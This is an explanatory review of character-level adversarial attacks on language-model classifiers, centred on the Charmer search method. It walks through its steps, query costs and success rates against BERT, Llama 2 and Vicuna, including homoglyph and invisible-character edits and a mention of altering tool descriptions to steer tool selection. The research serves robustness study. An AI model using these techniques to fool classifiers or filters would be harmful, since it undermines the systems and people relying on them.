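# Character-level adversarial attacks on language models: how they work, why they transfer poorly and how robustness is measured

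## What a character-level attack is

A character-level adversarial attack changes a few letters, spaces or symbols in a text so that a language model gives a wrong answer while a person still reads the text correctly. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The model had been trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and it correctly classified "it 's a charming and often affecting journey" as positive. When the attack changed "charming" to "%harming", BERT classified the sentence as negative.

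The altered sentence is an adversarial example, an input changed so that a model's answer becomes wrong while the right answer for a human reader stays the same. Changing "good" to "bad" can also flip a classifier's answer, but the result isn't an adversarial example because the right answer changes too. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) call changes that keep the right answer the same "label-preserving modifications".

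Ordinary typing errors disturb models too, and research on typos overlaps with research on attacks. Typists make errors by accident, while an attacker tries out edits, or computes their likely effect, and keeps the most damaging one. An attacker therefore needs far fewer edits to break a model. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) swapped two neighbouring letters in every German word of four letters or more. One translation system fell from 34.22 to 3.39 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Real human errors, collected from Wikipedia revisions and the writing of language learners and put into about 40% of the words, reduced the same system's score to 10.68. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier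 from 90.3% to 45.8% with one chosen edit per text. The tasks differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the difference in the number of errors is large.

Accidental errors also follow patterns that a developer can imitate in training. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports substantial gains on natural errors after training on the right mix of artificial ones, which had to include deletions and insertions. Belinkov and Bisk had left those two out and found no such gain. An attacker isn't limited to typical mistakes and can look for ones the training missed.

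### The kinds of edit

Most attacks use a few kinds of edit. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin et al., 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that inserts, deletes, replaces and swaps characters. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji et al., 2018) also used inserted spaces and visible look-alikes. The first six examples below come from these two papers.

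| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Team | Tezam |
| Deletion | Team | Tem |
| Replacement | Team | Texm |
| Swap of neighbouring letters | Team | Taem |
| Inserted space | awful | awf ul |
| Visible look-alike | foolish | fo0lish |
| Homoglyph | Latin "a" | Cyrillic "а" |
| Invisible character | a plain word | the same word with a zero-width space inside |

An inserted space looks like a trivial slip, but software that separates words at spaces now finds two words where there was one.

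The last two rows depend on how computers store text. Every character has a number in the Unicode standard, and two characters with different numbers, called homoglyphs, can look the same on a screen. According to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, publishes one list of characters that fonts are meant to draw identically and another of characters that people commonly confuse. Other characters have no width, so an attacker can hide them inside a sentence. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 of these, including the zero-width space (U+200B). An attacker can also use control characters to change how the surrounding text is displayed. A backspace character (U+0008) can remove its neighbour from the display while both remain in the stored text, and U+202E reverses the direction of display.

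*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested these edits outside the laboratory by sending altered messages over SMS and over RCS, its newer replacement. Homoglyphs and invisible characters both arrived intact, and the messages looked the same on Android and iOS phones. However, according to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), most popular large language models read many homoglyphs as the intended character, so the researchers had to search for exceptions, such as one variant of the digit "7".

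### Why one letter matters to the model

Most language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these units. Each token then selects its embedding, a row in a table of vectors, and the neural network receives only those vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write this process as f(S) = f̂(G(S)T), where S is the text, G the tokenizer, T the table of embeddings and f̂ the network.

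Many classifiers in 2018 used whole words from a fixed dictionary as tokens. Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both based their attacks on the observation that such a dictionary holds only a tiny fraction of possible strings. Seven letters alone allow 26⁷ combinations, about eight billion. Almost any misspelling is therefore missing from the dictionary, and the model replaces it with the single vector it uses for all unknown words, so an attacker who misspells "terrible" in effect deletes it.

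BERT and most later models use word pieces. A frequent word has its own token, while the tokenizer splits a rare or misspelled word into shorter fragments. One wrong letter can replace a familiar token with several rare ones, whose vectors the model learned in other contexts. BERT's tokenizer splits "%harming" into a percent sign and "harming", which it may split further. The model then receives something close to "harm" instead of a word of praise. This plausibly explains the flip, though nobody has tested this particular case.

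Counts of unknown tokens suggest that splitting a word into different fragments is damaging enough by itself. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked the sentences that their attack, Charmer, produced against BERT. On four of five datasets, none contained an unknown token, and on the fifth about 11% did. Barring the characters responsible left the attack's success rate on that dataset unchanged at 97.68%. TextBugger relies much more on unknown tokens, which appeared in 17% to 50% of its sentences, depending on the dataset. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on fact-checking systems, describes homoglyphs and invisible characters as breaking tokenization, so that the model receives unknown tokens or the wrong fragments.

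A misspelling can also mislead a model that takes single characters as input, even though such a model has no fixed vocabulary. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) examined a classifier that computes a vector for each word from its letters, and looked at which words were nearest after one edit. For "loral", a misspelling of "local", the nearest were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the first five. The paper attributes this to the model having a vector for every possible string, which packs the vectors so densely that a small change can put a word's vector near that of a different word.

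### Distance, robustness and success

To compare attacks, researchers usually measure the size of a change by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. In an example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, "Helo" (one deletion), "Hallo" (one replacement) and "Helloo" (one insertion) are at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2.

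The calculation runs from left to right. If the two texts begin with the same character, it removes that character from both. If they begin with different characters, it counts one edit and removes the first character from one text, the other, or both, whichever leads to the fewest edits in total. When one text runs out, each character left in the other adds one edit. Swapping two adjacent characters doesn't count as a single edit, so "Taem" is at distance 2 from "Team", while a homoglyph or an invisible character adds 1, like any other replacement or insertion. The distance doesn't account for meaning or appearance, so "likes" and "lies" are only one deletion apart.

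Robustness can be defined exactly in terms of Levenshtein distance. A model f is k-robust at a text S if f(S′) = f(S) for every text S′ within Levenshtein distance k of S. The BERT classifier is not 1-robust at the sentence about the charming journey, because the edit with the percent sign changes its answer. Proving that a model is k-robust is much harder, since the number of texts to check grows exponentially with k. A failed attack is not proof, because it may have missed an adversarial example. The definition also doesn't include a human judgment of meaning. Any S′ within distance k that changes the model's answer counts as an adversarial example, on the assumption that such a small edit preserves the meaning.

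Experiments usually report the attack success rate (ASR) instead. This is the share of attacked inputs, normally ones the model classified correctly before the attack, that the attack causes it to misclassify. The BERT classifier correctly classified 806 of 872 unchanged review sentences, a clean accuracy of 92.43%. Charmer, limited to one edit per sentence, reached an ASR of 64.02%, or 516 of those 806. With up to ten edits it reached 100%, so an ASR means little without the edit limit.

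### What the attacker can see

Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can observe. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each part of the input would increase the model's error. HotFlip uses these gradients to rank every possible character replacement after one forward and one backward pass through the network.

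With score access, the attacker sends texts to the model and sees its probabilities as well as its final answer. If an edit lowers the probability of the right answer from 99% to 70%, the attacker knows that it helped and can build on it. DeepWordBug and Charmer need only this access. It was realistic to assume that commercial services gave such access when Li and colleagues wrote. For example, ParallelDots' sentiment service returned a confidence value for each of its three classes.

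If a service returns only its final answer, the attacker learns whether an edit worked but not which failed edits came close. An attacker may also have no access to the target, or may not want to show up in its logs. In either case, the remaining option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on another model, the source, and uses it unchanged on the target. Li and colleagues reported that texts made against their own offline models also fooled several online services.

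Researchers call an attack "black-box" whether the attacker sees the model's scores, sees only its final answers, or transfers examples from another model. These settings give the attacker very different amounts of information, so two black-box success rates may not measure the same thing.

### Five classification tasks

Much of the evidence comes from five public English datasets. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In AG-News, it classifies a news item as world news, sports, business or science and technology. The other three datasets use pairs of texts. In MNLI, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The new rights are nice enough" neither implies nor contradicts "Everyone really likes the newest benefits". QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the model decides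 whether the sentence contains the answer. In RTE, which has only 277 test items, it decides whether a short passage implies a given statement. In these three pair tasks, Abad Rocamora and colleagues let the attack change only the second text.

### From translation errors to spelling defences

Ebrahimi and colleagues trace research on disguised text back to attacks on simple spam filters in 2004 and 2005. They also mention 2017 work in which adding spaces or dots between letters drastically changed the scores given by Perspective, Google's detector of toxic comments.

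Belinkov and Bisk clearly showed this weakness in neural language systems. They also tested spell-checking as a remedy by running texts with natural errors through Google's spell-checker and then through Google Translate. The checker raised the BLEU score for French from 16.7 to 21.4, compared with 43.3 for clean text, and slightly lowered the score for Czech. Their errors were not aimed at any particular model, but HotFlip, which followed within weeks, chose character changes to fool a specific one. In one of its examples, a news classifier labelled a report about a township's birthday as world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label it as science and technology with 95% confidence.

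DeepWordBug showed in January 2018 that an attacker did not need gradients. Across eight datasets, it reduced the accuracy of a word-level network by 68% on average and that of a character-level network by 48%. At the end of that year, TextBugger attacked commercial products. It fooled Amazon's text-analysis service every time on IMDB film reviews, in 4.61 seconds, though it also replaced whole words. Li and colleagues, who developed TextBugger, notified the companies, which promised fixes.

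Researchers then proposed two defences. Pruthi and colleagues put a word-recognition model in front of the classifier to restore misspelled words. This raised accuracy under their one-edit attack from 45.8% to 75%, a better result than ordinary spell-checkers or adversarial training achieved. In *Robust Encodings* (2020), Jones, Jia and colleagues mapped words and their likely misspellings to shared codes. But in December 2020, Eger and Benz published a catalogue of nine low-level attacks, including visual and phonetic misspellings, and found that RoBERTa, a retrained and stronger version of BERT, failed on them. They also argued that such attacks are more realistic on social media than the paraphrases most researchers were studying.

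Researchers nevertheless focused on token-level attacks, which replace or insert whole words or word pieces and make gradients easier to use. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues wrote that character-level attacks had "lost relevance" because the spelling defences were so strong. But neither defence had brought BERT back to its accuracy on clean text, and both had been tested against attackers who could alter only certain characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues built Charmer to find out what would happen without those limits.

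## How an attack finds the characters to change

Charmer treats the choice of edits as a search problem. The attacker starts with a text S, its right class y and a limit of k edits, and looks for the text S′ within Levenshtein distance k of S on which the model does worst. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write this goal as maximising L(f(S′), y), where the loss L rises as the model's scores f(S′) shift from the right class towards a wrong one.

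An attacker can't try every possible altered text. The sentences in SST-2, the film-review dataset, use 55 different characters. Even if the attacker only added characters at the front of a sentence, a limit of two edits would allow 3,081 texts, and a limit of ten would allow more than 10¹⁷. The Charmer attack avoids this growth with a greedy search, which finds the most damaging single edit, makes it, and then looks for the most damaging single edit to the altered text. The work then grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits. But a greedy search can miss a pair of edits that do little separately but fool the model together.

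### Every edit as a replacement

Charmer first adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters of the text, so that insertions, deletions and replacements all become the same operation. "Hello" becomes "·H·e·l·l·o·". A text of |S| characters gains |S| + 1 slots, for a total of 2|S| + 1 positions, or 11 for "Hello".

Every single-character edit is now a replacement at one position. Filling an empty slot inserts a character, replacing a character with an empty slot deletes it, and replacing it with another character substitutes it. Charmer then removes the remaining slots to get ordinary text. For example, if it fills the slot after the "e" in "Hello" with another "e", the result is "Heello". Different choices sometimes produce the same text, as when deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo", so multiplying the number of positions by the number of options slightly overcounts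 the distinct edits.

At each position, an attack can choose the empty slot or any character from an alphabet, Γ. Abad Rocamora and colleagues built each dataset's alphabet from the characters already in that dataset, to avoid introducing characters that would look out of place. This kept most homoglyphs out of their tests. QNLI's alphabet of 233 characters contains some Greek and Cyrillic letters, but the other four alphabets have only 55 to 82 characters, mostly ordinary letters, digits and punctuation.

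### Scoring a candidate

To compare candidates, Charmer uses a loss that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in 2017 for attacks on image classifiers:

L(f(S), y) = max over ŷ ≠ y of f(S)_ŷ − f(S)_y

f(S)_y is the model's score for the right class, and the maximum is the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose a model gives a positive review a probability of 0.99 for "positive" and 0.01 for "negative". The loss is 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. An edit that moves the probabilities to 0.70 and 0.30 raises the loss to −0.40, and another that moves them to 0.45 and 0.55 raises it to 0.10. A loss above zero means the model has misclassified the text. AG-News has four classes, and only the highest-scoring of the three wrong ones counts towards the loss, so the attack pushes the model towards the wrong class whose score is closest to the right one's.

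Carlini and Wagner capped the loss at zero. Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed the cap because several edits in the same batch may fool the model, and a capped loss couldn't rank them.

### One round of the search

The review sentence "it 's a charming and often affecting journey ." has 46 characters, including spaces and the final full stop, and therefore 93 positions. A round of Charmer on this sentence runs as follows.

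1. Charmer puts a space at each of the 93 positions in turn. If a position already holds a space, Charmer deletes it instead. The model scores the 93 resulting texts.
2. Charmer keeps the n positions where this test raised the loss most. The standard setting is n = 20.
3. At each of these positions it tries all 55 characters and the empty slot, which makes 20 × 56 = 1,120 texts.
4. It adopts the text with the highest loss.
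5. If the model misclassifies that text, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise Charmer goes back to step 1 with the altered text, until it has used up its k edits.

Substituting a space quickly tests how much the model depends on a position. Replacing the "c" of "charming" with a space leaves "harming" as a separate word, which probably raised the loss sharply. In step 3, Charmer also tried deleting the "c" but selected the percent sign instead, so "%harming" must have raised BERT's loss at least as much as "harming" did.

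Charmer scores all positions again after each edit because the edit changes which positions matter. Once an edit makes the tokenizer split "charming" into different fragments, the model may rely more on "affecting". A second edit to "charming" might then have little effect, while editing a position that ranked low at first could now change the model's answer. An attack that ranks positions only once would miss these changes.

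### The cost in queries

Each text that the model scores counts as one query. A text of |S| characters has 2|S| + 1 positions to edit, so trying every possible single-character edit takes (2|S| + 1) × (|Γ| + 1) queries, where Γ is the set of characters the attack can use. Charmer uses 2|S| + 1 queries to test the positions, keeps n of them, and uses another n × (|Γ| + 1) queries to try characters there. SST-2 sentences have 213.72 positions on average, and the longest AG-News item, at 844 characters, has 1,689. The table gives the resulting number of queries for one edit.

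| Search | Average SST-2 sentence (55 characters in the alphabet) | Longest AG-News item (82 characters in the alphabet) |
|---|---|---|
| Every single edit | about 12,000 | about 140,000 |
| Charmer, n = 20 | about 1,330 | about 3,350 |
| Charmer-Fast, n = 1 | about 270 | about 1,770 |

Reducing n from 20 to 1 cuts queries by about 80% on the average review but only about 47% on the long news item, where testing the positions alone takes 1,689 queries.

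Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose n = 20 after testing nine values between 1 and 70 on BERT and SST-2, with one edit allowed. The success rate rose with n, but only slowly after 20, while the running time kept growing. Picking the n positions at random saved about a quarter of a second per sentence but fooled the model much less often at every value of n. The test with a space therefore finds vulnerable positions, though it can miss one where a space does little harm and another character would do more.

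A smaller n also leads to more edits. On BERT and SST-2, Charmer needed 1.47 edits on average with n = 20, and Charmer-Fast needed 1.74. Multiplying by the number of queries per edit gives roughly 2,000 queries per sentence for Charmer and 470 for Charmer-Fast. These queries took 1.27 and 0.34 seconds on the researchers' own graphics processor, which handled many texts at once. An attacker who sends the same texts to a commercial service one at a time would wait longer, might have to pay for each, and would leave a conspicuous series of nearly identical requests in the logs. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which proposes a transfer attack instead, argues that the number of queries makes such methods hard to use in practice.

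Charmer needs access to the model's scores because steps 1 and 4 both compare losses. If the attacker saw only final answers, nearly all of the 93 test texts in the example might be labelled "positive", leaving nothing to rank. The attacker could still try single edits one at a time until the answer changed, but an average SST-2 sentence has tens of millions of possible combinations of two edits.

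### Success on BERT and its relatives

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to attack versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) that other researchers had trained on the five classification tasks. They used at most 1,000 texts from each dataset and allowed Charmer ten edits per text, or twenty on AG-News, whose texts are much longer.

Charmer fooled BERT on all 806 SST-2 sentences it attacked. One edit was enough for 516 of them, and the other 290 took about 2.3 edits each. The closest rival was TextFooler, a 2020 attack that uses the model's scores to rank words and then replaces them greedily. It succeeded on 95.16% of the sentences and changed 17.17 characters on average.

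TextFooler's edit counts are higher partly because it replaces whole words and is not designed to minimize character edits. Replacing "charming" with "cutie", for example, counts as six edits. Success rates are easier to compare. Charmer's success rate on SST-2 is less than five percentage points higher than TextFooler's, but on AG-News it is 98.51%, compared with 78.98% for TextFooler. Charmer also uses far fewer edits on AG-News, 3.68 compared with 53.18.

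The number of edits varies widely around the average of 3.68. An AG-News item about a research grant for the study of peptides needed two insertions, which changed "Study" to "StuJdy" and the news agency "AP" to "AFP". BERT then classified it as world news instead of science and technology. An item about a private spaceflight contest took about sixteen edits, including "SeZond" for "Second" and "YuQan" for "Human", and a reader would almost certainly notice them. Fooling the model does not show that such edits preserve the meaning.

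Charmer's most common edits across the datasets were insertions of punctuation and symbols, such as brackets, full stops, question marks, and percent or dollar signs. In AG-News and QNLI, they tended to fall near the start of the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the AG-News model may rely on the headline, which comes first in most items.

### Llama 2 and Vicuna

To turn a large language model into a classifier, the researchers placed the text inside an instruction. For SST-2, the prompt began with "Is the given review positive or negative?", followed by the review and "The answer is". They gave this prompt to Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model Meta released in 2023, and compared the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Charmer changed only the review and used these probabilities in its loss. The researchers repeated the experiment with Vicuna 7B, another open chat model from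 2023.

Querying these models takes much more computation than querying BERT, so the researchers used only Charmer-Fast and shortened its first step. They masked each token in turn, kept the ten that raised the loss most when masked, and tested at most 40 character positions within those ten tokens. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on each model.

| Model | Attack | SST-2 | AG-News | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
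|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Charmer | 100 | 98.51 | 100 | 97.68 | 97.01 |
| RoBERTa | Charmer | 99.51 | 96.88 | 100 | 97.86 | 97.24 |
| ALBERT | Charmer | 100 | 97.13 | 100 | 96.23 | 100 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Charmer-Fast | 95.47 | not tested | not tested | 93.51 | 97.10 |
| Vicuna 7B | Charmer-Fast | 91.89 | not tested | not tested | 98.35 | 89.05 |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues claim a success rate above 95% on every benchmark they studied, including those with the two chat models. The rate was above 95% for all fifteen combinations of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT with the five datasets, but not for three of the six chat-model cases: Llama 2 on QNLI, and Vicuna on SST-2 and RTE.

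The shortened first step explains the shortfall on Llama 2. When the researchers tested every position instead of only those in ten tokens, success on QNLI rose from 93.51% to 96.82%, and the time per text rose from 5.66 to 10.30 seconds. On SST-2 and RTE, the same change raised success by one percentage point or less. They report no such test for Vicuna, so its lower figures could come from the shortened first step, the use of n = 1, or the model itself.

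Even with the shortcut, Charmer-Fast did better on Llama 2 than every other attack in the comparison. On QNLI it needed 2.40 edits on average, and the next best attack, TextFooler, had a success rate of only 64.04%. The lead was smallest on RTE, where Charmer-Fast reached 97.10% and BERT-Attack, which also replaces words, reached 90.78%. The Vicuna comparison is unreliable because some of its figures were probably copied by mistake. TextFooler's four figures for Vicuna on SST-2 are identical to its figures for Llama 2 on QNLI, and DeepWordBug's figures on RTE are identical for the two models.

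### How other attacks search

Earlier character-level attacks left out one or more parts of Charmer's search. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, DeepWordBug first identifies the most important words and then puts a random typo into each. It doesn't search for the most damaging character or rank the words again after an edit. Skipping these steps makes it fast, at 0.22 seconds per SST-2 sentence, but it needs more than twice as many edits as Charmer and fails on almost a fifth of the sentences.

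TextBugger also ranks words once. It then tries a random sample of typos in an important word and keeps the best, so it tests somewhat more edits per word than DeepWordBug but still only a few of those possible. Its success rate on SST-2 was 68.49%, compared with 81.39% for DeepWordBug.

The attack by Pruthi and colleagues is slow on longer texts because it tries every edit that its rules allow, makes the best one, and starts again, without first narrowing down the positions. It took 4.86 seconds on short reviews and 49.47 seconds on the longer AG-News items, compared with 8.74 seconds for Charmer on AG-News.

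The rules of the attack by Pruthi and colleagues exclude many edits. The attack may not change the first or last letter of a word, edit a word of fewer than four letters, edit the same word twice, or use anything except lowercase English letters. When it replaces a letter, the new one must be a neighbour on the keyboard. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer on the undefended BERT model under all of these rules except the keyboard rule, and its success rate on SST-2 fell only from 100% to 96.65%. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues reached 90.94%, so the shared rules account for little more than a third of its 9.06-point shortfall. The keyboard rule or differences in the search must account for the rest.

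An attack that Yang and colleagues published in 2020 is closer to Charmer's design. It masks each character in turn, measures the loss, and modifies the characters that matter most. However, it can't make insertions, the kind of edit Charmer made most often, and it doesn't score the positions again after an edit.

Other researchers used gradients to avoid trying so many texts. HotFlip estimates the effect of each replacement from the gradient, but this works only if the model takes single characters as input. A model like BERT has no vector for the letter "c" in "charming", so the attacker can't compute the effect of changing it. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) partly solves this problem with an attack called CWBA. It uses gradients to find the most vulnerable words, splits them into word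 pieces, and replaces a piece with a similar one, which has much the same effect as changing a few characters.

Word pieces are discrete, but gradients can only be computed for quantities that vary smoothly. Liu and colleagues therefore used a standard approximation called Gumbel-softmax, which lets their attack, CWBA, search over weighted blends of pieces. They also added terms that favour short, similar-looking changes, and reported higher success and fewer edits than earlier attacks. In the later comparison with Charmer, CWBA succeeded on 72.92% of SST-2 sentences, with an average of 8.55 edits, and took 33.81 seconds per sentence. Unlike Charmer, it requires access to the model's parameters.

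Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried gradients in Charmer. Their variant, PGA-Charmer, gives the candidate texts weights that sum to one and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. It then adjusts the weights to raise the loss and picks the text with the largest weight. The average doesn't correspond to any actual text, so it may fool the model even when the chosen text doesn't. On RTE, PGA-Charmer took 0.65 seconds instead of Charmer's 2.50, but the success rate fell from 97.01% to 72.64%. On SST-2, the success rate fell by only 2.48 percentage points, but PGA-Charmer needed 2.68 edits instead of 1.47 and saved less than a fifth of a second.

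The table compares the attacks on BERT, with the average number of character edits and the average time per text.

| Attack | SST-2: success | Edits | Seconds | AG-News: success | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.22 | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.81 |
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 1.75 | 50.85% | 19.79 | 1.53 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.94% | 2.22 | 4.86 | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.47 |
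| CWBA | 72.92% | 8.55 | 33.81 | 86.72% | 15.71 | 174.15 |
| TextFooler | 95.16% | 17.17 | 0.90 | 78.98% | 53.18 | 3.75 |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% | 1.74 | 0.34 | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.12 |
| Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 |

Charmer-Fast sets n = 1, so it tries characters at only one position per round, yet on both datasets it succeeds more often than every rival and with fewer edits. Searching many positions therefore can't be the main reason for Charmer's lead. More likely reasons are that it tries every character at the chosen position and rescores the positions after each edit. No experiment in the paper removes these features one at a time, so their individual contributions are unknown.

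There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The researchers ran the rival attacks with their default settings, which other authors had chosen for other purposes. The average number of edits can also be misleadingly low for an attack that fails on difficult texts. On RTE, Charmer-Fast averaged 1.36 edits and Charmer 1.55, but Charmer-Fast succeeded only 89.55% of the time, and the texts on which it failed needed more edits.

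### Wider and cheaper searches since 2024

Later work has changed both the greedy step and the choice of positions. *SEEM* (2025) describes an attack on models that choose which software tool to use. The attacker alters a tool's description, first by changing words and then by editing characters with a beam search. Charmer keeps only the best text after each edit, while a beam search keeps several and tries further edits on all of them. Unlike a greedy search, it can therefore recover when the best first edit doesn't lead to a successful attack. However, keeping five texts instead of one takes about five times as many queries in each later round.

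*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) aims to reduce the number of queries an attacker needs to find the important parts of a text. Compared with a greedy baseline, its hybrid method lowered the average from 425 queries to 362 on IMDB film reviews, with success steady at 98%, and from 154 to 138 on AG-News, with little change in success. These reductions are modest, and they don't show how much the same method would reduce queries in a search over single characters.

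Some of Charmer's developers saved even more queries with LEAF, an attack introduced in *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025). They needed a fast attack for training the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. LEAF tries a space at each of a fixed number of random positions, keeps the position with the highest loss, and tries the same number of random characters there. With the number set to 50, each edit takes 100 queries however long the text is. Because every text needs the same number of queries, the attack can also process a whole batch at once.

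For a batch of 128 texts, LEAF took 3.23 seconds with this setting and 1.83 seconds with 20 positions and characters. Charmer took 15.17 seconds with n = 1 and 118.19 seconds with n = 20. LEAF can easily miss the most damaging edit because it tries only a random sample of positions and characters, but training doesn't require the worst edit every time. The researchers tested the finished encoders using Charmer with n = 20.

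All of these methods need the model's scores. *SEP-Attack* describes two attacks, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack, that use only the model's final answers. LeapAttack estimates the boundary between two answers and gradually moves its adversarial examples closer to it. HQA-Attack uses word vectors to find the direction in which to improve its examples. Single letters have no comparable vectors in a model such as BERT, so this approach can't be applied directly to character edits.

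## Whether the changed text still means the same

Charmer doesn't check whether an altered text still has the same correct answer, so some of the texts it counts as successes may not be adversarial examples.

People can judge whether the right answer has changed, but an attack may try thousands of texts for one sentence, so researchers usually rely on automatic proxies for meaning. Besides Levenshtein distance, Abad Rocamora and colleagues report USE similarity and perplexity, though they warn against relying on perplexity. USE similarity compares the original and altered sentences as vectors computed by a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Perplexity measures how improbable the altered text is according to a language model.

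Studies also differ in what they require an attack to preserve. For a classifier, the correct label is enough. Many researchers want the whole meaning to stay the same, and some also want readers to notice nothing unusual. A text can meet one of these requirements and fail another. When Charmer changed "AP" to "AFP" in a news item, the text credited a different news agency but was still about science. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite case. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

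### How readers judge word substitutions

One argument for character edits is that token-level attacks often fail to preserve the meaning of the text. Token-level attacks replace a word with one that a program rates as a synonym or a good fit for the sentence, and the program is often wrong. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

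Morris and colleagues showed people original and altered texts side by side and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym attack, averaged 2.70. Earlier studies often asked instead how "similar" two texts were, but people may call two sentences similar because they share nearly every word, even if the one new word reverses the meaning.

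The researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits until its texts scored about 4. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors of the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the vectors of the two sentences, and they rejected any change that added a grammar error. TextFooler's success rate on five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. The limit on word vectors caused most of the drop, since removing it raised the rate to between 53% and 87%. Strict limits also reject some good substitutions, so the drop doesn't prove that every rejected text had changed in meaning.

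*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported more favourable results. When people labelled original and altered texts, the labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. These results are compatible with the low ratings from Morris and colleagues, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognizably positive.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured both labels and meaning by surveying 378 people, compared with ten in the study by Morris and colleagues. They ran nine word-based attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews. Each participant first saw five altered and five unchanged texts, one at a time, and judged the sentiment of each and whether a computer had altered it. Participants then compared four other altered texts with their originals and rated whether they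 kept the original meaning, from 1 ("no") through 2 ("somehow") and 3 ("almost") to 4 ("yes"). The table shows three of the attacks and the overall results.

| Texts | Readers gave the right sentiment | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
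| Unchanged texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | not applicable |

In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the original. They also mislabelled 11.22% of the unchanged texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. For TextFooler and three other attacks, readers' accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy on unchanged texts, but BAE reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

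BAE can change a sentence's meaning partly because, like BERT-Attack, it uses a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, and a word of the opposite meaning often fits just as well. In the comparison by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, BAE changed "it 's a charming and often affecting journey" to "it 's a dark and often winding journey". A classifier that labels the new sentence negative is arguably correct.

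Dyrmishi and colleagues' sampling probably lowered the ratings for meaning somewhat. They chose texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, so their sample may contain a larger share of heavily altered texts than an attack normally produces. Heavier changes lowered the ratings for meaning but had no measurable effect on how often readers chose the right label.

Small tests by an attack's own developers can also give more favourable results. For *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), three people judged 100 altered texts per task. Their majority answer was correct for 85% of the altered IMDB film reviews, compared with the 71.1% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for the same attack. The IMDB reviews may have been easier to label, since Dyrmishi and colleagues used only texts of up to 50 words. A majority of three people also makes fewer mistakes than one person.

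A later attack, TextGrad, uses gradients to choose its substitutions. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, its developers reported that 56.5% of their attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. *TextGrad* (2022) allows the attack to change up to a quarter of the tokens, which leaves a lot of room for such changes. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) measures grammar instead, and reports that 56.5% of TextFooler's texts had more errors than their originals, compared with 34.7% when people chose the substitutions.

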